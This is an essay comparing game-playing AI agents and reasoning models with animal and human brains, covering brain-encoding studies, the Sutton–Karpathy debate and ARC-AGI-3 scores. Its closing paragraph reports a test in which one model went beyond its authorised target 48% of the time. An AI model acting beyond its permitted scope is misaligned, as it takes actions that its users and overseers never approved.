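Such a match doesn't show that DQN and the players use the information in the same way. Delfosse and colleagues found that their Pong agents depended on the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball almost perfectly. A network that tracked the paddle would therefore produce many of the same distances as one that tracked the ball.

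In Enduro, a DQN filter that detected cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in every player. A filter that detected the score display was among the worst in five of the six players. The score display changes whenever DQN receives a reward, but a player doesn't need to look at it to drive.

Filters that ignored the weather and time of day also matched the posterior parietal cortex better than they matched early visual areas. Cross told Medical Xpress (2021) that development shapes the human brain to locate objects whatever their colour, whereas DQN has to learn this from scratch. If so, the player's brain and DQN acquired a similar representation in different ways.

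### Networks with random weights

Cross and colleagues didn't test an untrained network. In *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) added this control, using about 15 hours of brain scans from each of five people playing Super Mario Bros. Their networks had the same layout but different training: one learned to play from rewards with PPO, others learned to predict a person's button presses, another learned to predict the internal activity of an image-recognition network, and the last kept its random starting weights.

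The PPO agent predicted brain activity best, followed by the networks that imitated people. But the networks differed by less than one percentage point in how much of the variation in brain activity they explained, and the untrained network did almost as well as the PPO agent. The maps of which brain regions each network predicted well were also nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.97.

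An untrained network can do this because random filters still respond to the picture. Mario looks much the same every time he jumps, so some combination of random units will respond to jumps, and the fitting procedure can find it. Paugam and colleagues suspect that video games are especially prone to this problem because they reuse the same few images.

The PPO agent's predictions of brain activity steadily improved as it learned to get further in the game. But on two levels left out of the training, every network's predictions were much worse, and on average the untrained network did better than the imitators. *eLife*'s assessment of the paper calls the evidence on this point incomplete, because the fitted weights may have been too closely tailored to the original levels, regardless of the networks' quality.

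Haberland, Ruge and Frimmel (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*. They scanned 23 people playing three Atari games and compared DQN with two of its successors, Ape-X and SEED. The table gives scores for two of the games.

| Player | Training frames | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
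| DQN | 60 million | 43 | 761 |
| Ape-X | 800 million | 470 | 2,571 |
| SEED | 40 billion | 768 | 3,627 |
| People in the study | n/a | 70 | 1,347 |

Ape-X scored more than ten times as much as DQN in Breakout but predicted brain activity hardly any better, so playing well is not enough to make a network more like a brain. SEED predicted activity better, particularly in parietal and premotor areas, and most of its advantage came from the layer just after its recurrent memory. Memory is a plausible explanation, since people also remember what happened a moment ago, but SEED also had more units and 50 times as much training as Ape-X.

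SEED's early layers best predicted early visual areas, and its later layers accounted for more of the parietal and premotor cortex. Cross and colleagues had found no such consistent order in DQN, and Paugam and colleagues found none in their networks. A layout modelled on the visual cortex therefore doesn't guarantee that each layer matches the corresponding stage in the brain.

Haberland and colleagues also report that a network's layout alone was not enough to predict brain activity, which seems to conflict with the results from Super Mario Bros. The two teams used different games and fitting methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

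### Mice and agents with the same task

Recordings from single neurons allow a closer comparison than brain scans. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained mice to use a joystick to move a small object from a random place in a square arena to the centre. The mice received a drop of water when they succeeded. The team also trained 1,620 versions of a deep reinforcement learning agent on a simulation of the task. Each agent was an actor-critic, with one output that estimates the value of the current state and another that chooses the action.

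For each mouse, the researchers calculated the value of each object position from how soon a reward usually followed. They looked for neurons whose activity varied with position in the same way as these values. Among 5,273 neurons that responded to the object's position, 22.9% matched the values, against 17.9% expected by chance. The evidence was stronger for neurons that reflected which way the mouse tended to push the object from each position, which made up 17.4% of 2,090 suitable neurons, against 5.6% expected by chance. Both types were especially common in the posterior parietal cortex, and agents that performed the task better had more units of both types.

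In this task, value is higher closer to the centre, so a neuron could seem to represent value when it only represented place. To separate the two, the team gave ten times as much water for reaching one half of the central zone as for reaching the other. Activity in both the mice's neurons and the agents' units shifted towards the more rewarding side. In another test, the team disconnected the joystick and let the object move at random. Almost no neurons or units then represented the choice of direction, though the mice kept moving the joystick.

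Suppressing the parietal neurons lowered the mice's success rate to 77% of its usual level, whereas suppressing an area that processes touch made almost no difference.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation between scans and a network, because the team changed the reward and the control of the object and saw similar effects in both learners. But any learner must track how close it is to the goal and which way to push to do this task well. Suhaimi and colleagues write that the similarities "by no means prove that the brain uses the same algorithm", and suggest that learning to predict sensations could produce some of the same activity.

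### Decisions about moving dots

Comparing an agent with the brain can reveal more if researchers find out what makes the similarity disappear. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) did this in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, using a standard test for monkeys. Some dots on a screen drift left or right while many others jump at random, and the animal has to judge the overall direction.

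Looking for longer makes judgments of motion direction more accurate. If a single glance gives the right direction 60% of the time, the majority of three independent glances is right about 65% of the time, and the majority of five about 68%. Monkeys' brains seem to add up evidence in a similar way. Neurons in one visual area, MT, signal the motion visible at each moment. In a parietal area, LIP, activity builds up faster when the motion is clearer, and the animal responds when that activity reaches a certain level.

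The agents had convolutional layers and a recurrent memory, and they received images of 55 by 55 pixels and a reward of 1 for each correct answer. After training, they answered faster and more accurately when more of the dots moved together, as monkeys do. They also did better than the 80.3% that an ideal player could achieve from a single step of motion, so they must have combined several steps.

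The agents' internal activity also resembled the monkeys'. About 75% of the units in the layer that summarised the picture followed the current motion, like neurons in MT, and 73% of the units in the recurrent layer built up activity over time, like those in LIP. The researchers could also detect from the recurrent layer when an agent switched its preference before answering. As in monkeys, these switches were more common when the motion was unclear, and they corrected mistakes more often than they caused them.

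When the researchers removed the recurrent memory, the agents could still do the task, but they seemed to wait for one unusually clear moment of motion instead of adding up evidence. Agents that had only seen dots moving perfectly together didn't reliably combine evidence from several moments either. All these agents learned from reward, so learning from reward wasn't enough to make their decisions primate-like without recurrent memory and training on noisy motion.

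Wispinski and colleagues acknowledge that adding up evidence is thought to be the best solution to several tasks of this kind, so it isn't surprising that different learners arrive at it. In earlier research, networks that learned from correct answers instead of rewards developed similar mechanisms.

### Grid-like units in navigating agents

The best-known similarity between a navigating agent's network and an animal's brain involves grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that help animals keep track of where they are. Each grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, which together form a regular triangular pattern. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to work out its position from its speed and turns, and about a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns. The team then built the network into a deep reinforcement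 learning agent, which learned to navigate to goals and took shortcuts when new routes opened.

The researchers trained the position-tracking network to reproduce the simulated activity of place cells and of neurons that signal head direction, so the grid patterns did not come from reward. The patterns also depended on randomly switching off units during training.

In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete reported on more than 11,000 networks trained to track their position. Most learned to, but only about a tenth developed grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on details such as how the correct positions were encoded. The researchers concluded that such results may reflect the modellers' choices more than any general truth about what brains evolved to do.

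Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a mathematical theory of these networks, replied that grid patterns appear reliably under the conditions their theory predicts. They thereby defended the networks as a way to study when grids arise, but also conceded that the task of tracking position isn't enough by itself to produce them. Researchers also have to choose suitable training targets, and the successful targets drew on what neuroscientists already knew about the brain.

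### Reasoning models that read the game as text

Unlike DQN, people learning a new game may build a model of its rules. In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of such a model in brain scans of people learning Atari-style games. They used EMPA, the agent that infers a game's rules and plans with them, to estimate what a player would believe about the rules at each moment. Activity in the prefrontal cortex reflected these beliefs. When EMPA revised the rules it had inferred, activity changed there and in visual areas further back.

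*Reason to Play* used the same recordings to test large reasoning models, language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The 32 people in the study had each played six games in which every object was a plain coloured square, so they had to discover the rules by playing. The models received a text listing each object's colour and position, along with general hints about how such games work. They kept a record of what had happened and what they had written, but their weights didn't change.

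The researchers also found seven programming errors in the Double DQN agent that Tomov and colleagues had used. For example, its random exploration tried only two of the available actions. The researchers corrected the errors, gave the agent a cleaner input than pixels and searched for the best settings for each game, which makes their own comparison fairer to deep reinforcement learning. The steps in the table are the median number needed for a first win, averaged across games, counting only levels that the player won.

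| Player | Share of levels won | Steps to first win |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 73 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, a reasoning model | 65% | 71 |
| EMPA | 64% | 312 |
| Double DQN | 28% | 4,657 |

The percentages slightly favour the people, who moved on to the next level after a minute whether or not they had won, while the models had to win twice in a row. Other reasoning models did worse, and the smallest won 11% of the levels.

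The models didn't play fully like people either. After winning a level, people typically needed 32 steps to win it again, while the reasoning models needed between 45 and 88. This was partly because some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one. With its written reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3.2 won 18% of levels, down from 65%.

The team compared the models with brain scans from 21 of the players. They gave the models a description of each moment of a person's game and recorded the models' internal activity before the models wrote anything. In visual areas, the best models' predictions had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 with the measured brain activity, while the best deep reinforcement learning agent, EfficientZero V2, stayed below 0.015. The reasoning models were about ten times better in other regions too, including frontal ones. They also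 beat a numerical version of EMPA's rules, although that version left out how EMPA explores and plans.

Even a correlation of 0.10 explains only about 1% of the variation, though studies of people listening to stories report similar figures. The gap between the models is more informative. A reasoning model with random weights predicted brain activity about as well as the deep reinforcement learning agents did, while trained reasoning models predicted it more than six times better. What the network had learned made a large difference in this experiment, unlike in the one with Super Mario Bros.

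The models' advantage doesn't seem to come from reading text instead of seeing pictures. In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of the games to models trained on both images and text. With no instructions, one type of model reached an average correlation of 0.029 across the whole brain, compared with 0.013 for EMPA and 0.005 for Double DQN. But the comparison with Double DQN is weak because it used only how often the agent chose each action and left out the agent's hidden layers.

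Reasoning models learn mainly by predicting text, then from rewards for solving problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. People learn to see and act long before they can read. If a model that learned so differently from people can match the brain better than an agent that learned the games from reward, a good match is weak evidence that two systems learned the same way.

The details of *Reason to Play* support this conclusion. Cutting the models' record of earlier play to a tenth or giving them fewer hints about the games barely affected their predictions of brain activity. The match therefore reflected how the models represented the current state of the game rather than how they learned or planned. One model best predicted brain activity and a different one played most like people, just as different networks won the two contests in Mouse vs. AI.

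Research on ordinary pictures suggests the same conclusion. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used 1,000 captioned photographs and brain recordings from four people and six macaques. Language models predicted activity in the macaques' visual cortex in much the same pattern as in the human visual cortex. Some researchers had taken the models' success with humans as a sign that language shapes human vision, but macaques have no language. A caption and a visual system can both reflect what is in a scene without either depending on the other.

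The design of the network may also matter less than it seems. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine networks with different designs, using pictures of 62 objects. After training and fitting to brain data, all nine matched the human inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. We therefore can't tell from this test which of them works most like the brain.

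### Predicting the network from the brain

A stricter test is to predict the network's units from the brain's neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity always equals that of unit A in a network, and nothing in the brain corresponds to unit B. An encoding model, which predicts neurons from units, would predict the neuron perfectly by giving B a weight of zero. The reverse test would reveal the mismatch, because the neuron's activity couldn't be used to predict B.

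Muzellec and Kar (2025) introduced this test in *Reverse Predictivity*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study in March 2026. They compared image-recognition networks with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings.

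The researchers could predict the neurons' activity fairly well from the networks, but they could not predict many of the networks' units as well from the neurons. A limited sample of neurons might cause such a gap, so they also predicted one monkey's neurons from another's. Those predictions worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that the networks contain features that the monkeys' brains lack. The units that matched the brain were better at predicting behaviour.

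These results come from networks that label pictures, but DQN, which plays games, could have a similar mismatch. Its filter for the score display in Enduro was of little use for predicting the players' brain activity. An encoding model can ignore that filter, but a reverse test would count it against the agent if the players' brains had nothing similar.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes an even higher standard: a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's by no more than brain activity differs between individuals. This is hard to apply to games, because players soon stop seeing the same screens. On one level in *Reason to Play*, 14 of 21 people had made a unique series of moves by the fifth step. The researchers suggest also showing people recordings of play, which would let them measure how much responses to the same game vary between brains.

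## Whether capability requires learning like an animal

The reasoning models that did well in the brain comparisons learned mostly from text, which no animal does. This is relevant to two inferences people draw when they compare machines with animals: that an agent that learns like an animal is on the way to general ability (animal-like learning is sufficient), and that an agent that doesn't must stay limited (it is necessary). Either could be true without the other.

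### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, comes close to drawing both inferences. In 2025 he and David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes the shift they explore, from systems that learn only from human data to systems that learn through their own interactions. Sutton gave his reasons that September in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview. His argument goes roughly like this:

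- Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent needs a goal to tell a good action from a bad one.
- Real knowledge predicts what will happen after an action, so a learner can check it against what does happen.
- A language model learns from examples of what people wrote. It can predict what a person would say, but not how the world will respond.
- Animals learn by prediction and by trial and error. Nobody shows a squirrel examples of correct behaviour.

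Sutton concludes that language models are the wrong place to start. He thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "just a small veneer on the surface".

DQN wouldn't satisfy him either, because it has no model of what its actions lead to. The agent he describes learns such a model from everything it senses, since reward alone carries too little information.

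Patel's best objection is that a language model could supply the starting knowledge and then learn from experience. Sutton replies that this is possible in principle, but that researchers who start with human knowledge have always become attached to it and lost to those who used more general methods. He made this argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". In the same interview, he calls the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70, so it gives a reason to doubt language models but doesn't prove that they must fail.

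The squirrel is also a problem for the idea that animal-like learning is sufficient. Patel points out that all mammals seem to learn continually from experience, but almost none can do mathematics. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt and prepare a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to start by imitating its elders. Sutton accepts this but considers imitation a small addition to trial and error, though if so, it still accounts for much of the difference between what a squirrel and an engineer can do.

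### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, responded to the interview on 1 October 2025 with *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), which questions whether animals are the right model for this research. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) summarises his answers to two common examples of learning from scratch. AlphaZero taught itself Go, but Go is a closed game with fixed rules. Animals cope with an open world, but they don't start from nothing. A baby zebra runs within minutes of birth, which it couldn't have learned from random twitches of its muscles.

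If evolution did much of an animal's training in advance, a machine needs a head start too, and language models get theirs from human writing. Karpathy calls these models ghosts and describes them as "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents", in a passage lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*. Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts* quotes Karpathy's suggestion that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds.

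The zebra is good evidence that animals aren't blank slates, but Sutton's argument doesn't assume they are. He allows prior knowledge as long as the learner has a goal and can test what it knows. The abilities zebras inherit were also tested, because zebras that couldn't run died, whereas a collection of documents includes whatever people happened to write. The comparison with planes assumes that ghosts can become capable without learning like animals, which is the point in dispute.

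Karpathy and Sutton disagree less than the labels suggest. Karpathy agrees that no leading language model has a single clean algorithm that could be left to learn from the world on its own. In his review of 2025, reposted by hsu.cy (2025), he attributes most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Sutton accepts that a model trained to find proofs has a goal of sorts, but he regards mathematics as computation, whereas he thinks the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. A fair test of his view therefore needs tasks where the agent must find out what its actions do.

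### Superhuman scores on Atari

Atari results count against the claim that an agent must learn from as little experience as an animal to become capable. Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames to do so, or about 42 years of continuous play, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster*.

The scores don't show that an agent can do without the rest of animal learning. Agent57 learns from reward and prediction errors and has a form of curiosity, so in those respects it resembles an animal more than a language model does.

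They do show that these features aren't sufficient. Patel relays the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero, the planning agent EfficientZero builds on, had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton answers that its developers never set out to build one agent for all the games. But he also says that nobody has a good automatic method for making what a network learns in one situation carry over well to another, and that when it does carry over, researchers have usually found a suitable design by hand. DQN's learning carried over poorly, and it lost most of its skill at Space Invaders when the shields moved three pixels.

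### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 games that tests whether a player can learn something new. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable things such as keys, so players can rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and agents that pursue goals. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

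The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

If a typical successful person takes 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that matched people on every first level and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best of the leading models tested in March 2026 scored 0.5%.

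By autumn the leading models had nearly solved the games. The table combines figures from the foundation's March paper and from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*. The standard scores for the two November models come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026).

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | Standard setup | Best listed score |
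|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup, which produced the best scores of both Astra models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. People remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup also tests whether the model writes down what it will need later.

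The software around a model can matter as much as the model. *Twin* (2026) reports that one strong model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% inside ordinary coding software and 93.3% when that software also had it build and check a model of each game. The very low scores in March were therefore poor evidence of what the models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five of the public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of these versions. It took a median of 24 steps, compared with 23 for people. The model could clearly discover hidden rules, although the text versions dropped some of the spatial reasoning and the public games are easier than the private ones.

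### How the models learn a game

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pre-training (mostly learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment. Once trained, the model learns a new game quite differently from DQN. The standard instructions are little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, the model receives a text version of the screen and the level number after each action. It never sees its score, and its weights don't change.

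*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few actions to test an idea about a game's rules, then saves confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. Its weights are not trained on the test games, so what it learns goes into these notes and its reasoning. The agent scored 75.56 on a public competition leaderboard while running an openly available language model on a single graphics processor.

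This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. An agent that crosses out a rule after a failed test will act differently afterward, but the change lasts only as long as the notes do. Sutton wants new knowledge to go into the weights, where it would shape everything the agent does later, and ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

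Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared the models' methods with people's in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*. They had 64 people think aloud while playing the 25 public games, and analysed 144 games completed by people and 119 completed by language models with supporting software. In both groups, 49% of information-gathering actions tested a specific idea. But people tried things just to see what would happen in 41% of these actions, compared with 11% for the models.

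People also used vague descriptions more often than models did. One player said that an enemy followed their path, and planned a detour to lure it away. A model playing the same game listed the five rows that a patrolling enemy visited and worked out that its round trip took eight moves. Descriptions like the player's appeared in half of the human games and 14% of the models'. Some of this difference may come from how the reasoning was recorded, since models write their reasoning down as explicit claims and people don't say everything they think.

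### What the scores settle

The Atari and ARC-AGI-3 results show that an agent can become highly capable, at least at games, without learning like an animal. The models that mastered ARC-AGI-3 had a training history unlike any animal's. They still had to act, watch the result and revise their ideas, so Sutton is right that experience matters. But the ability to learn from experience can come largely from human writing and training on other tasks, as Patel suggested.

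The games may not have been unfamiliar to the models. The official test uses private games, but a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, because Gemini 3 used their numbering of colours although its instructions never mentioned it. Training on similar games would make the scores weaker evidence of general ability, without making the models' training any more like an animal's.

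The scores don't settle which is more efficient, because that depends on what one counts. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Not all of this difference reflects faster learning. The people in Liu and colleagues' study made 136 slips, such as clicking just outside a button, while the models made seven. After recognising all the main rules of a level, people took another 95 actions on average to finish it, and the models took another 49. The people had also been told to explain their thoughts in detail rather than to hurry.

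People cost far less per game than the model. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. These figures exclude the costs of training the model and raising the testers.

Reliability is even less certain. Every action in these games has a fixed effect and every level has a definite end, and ARC Prize cautions that the games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Performance can also depend heavily on settings. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning turned off.

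A capable model may also do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their permitted scope when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. One test doesn't show how Astra behaves elsewhere, but the difference suggests that developers can make a model much more reliable at staying within its scope without making it learn more like an animal.
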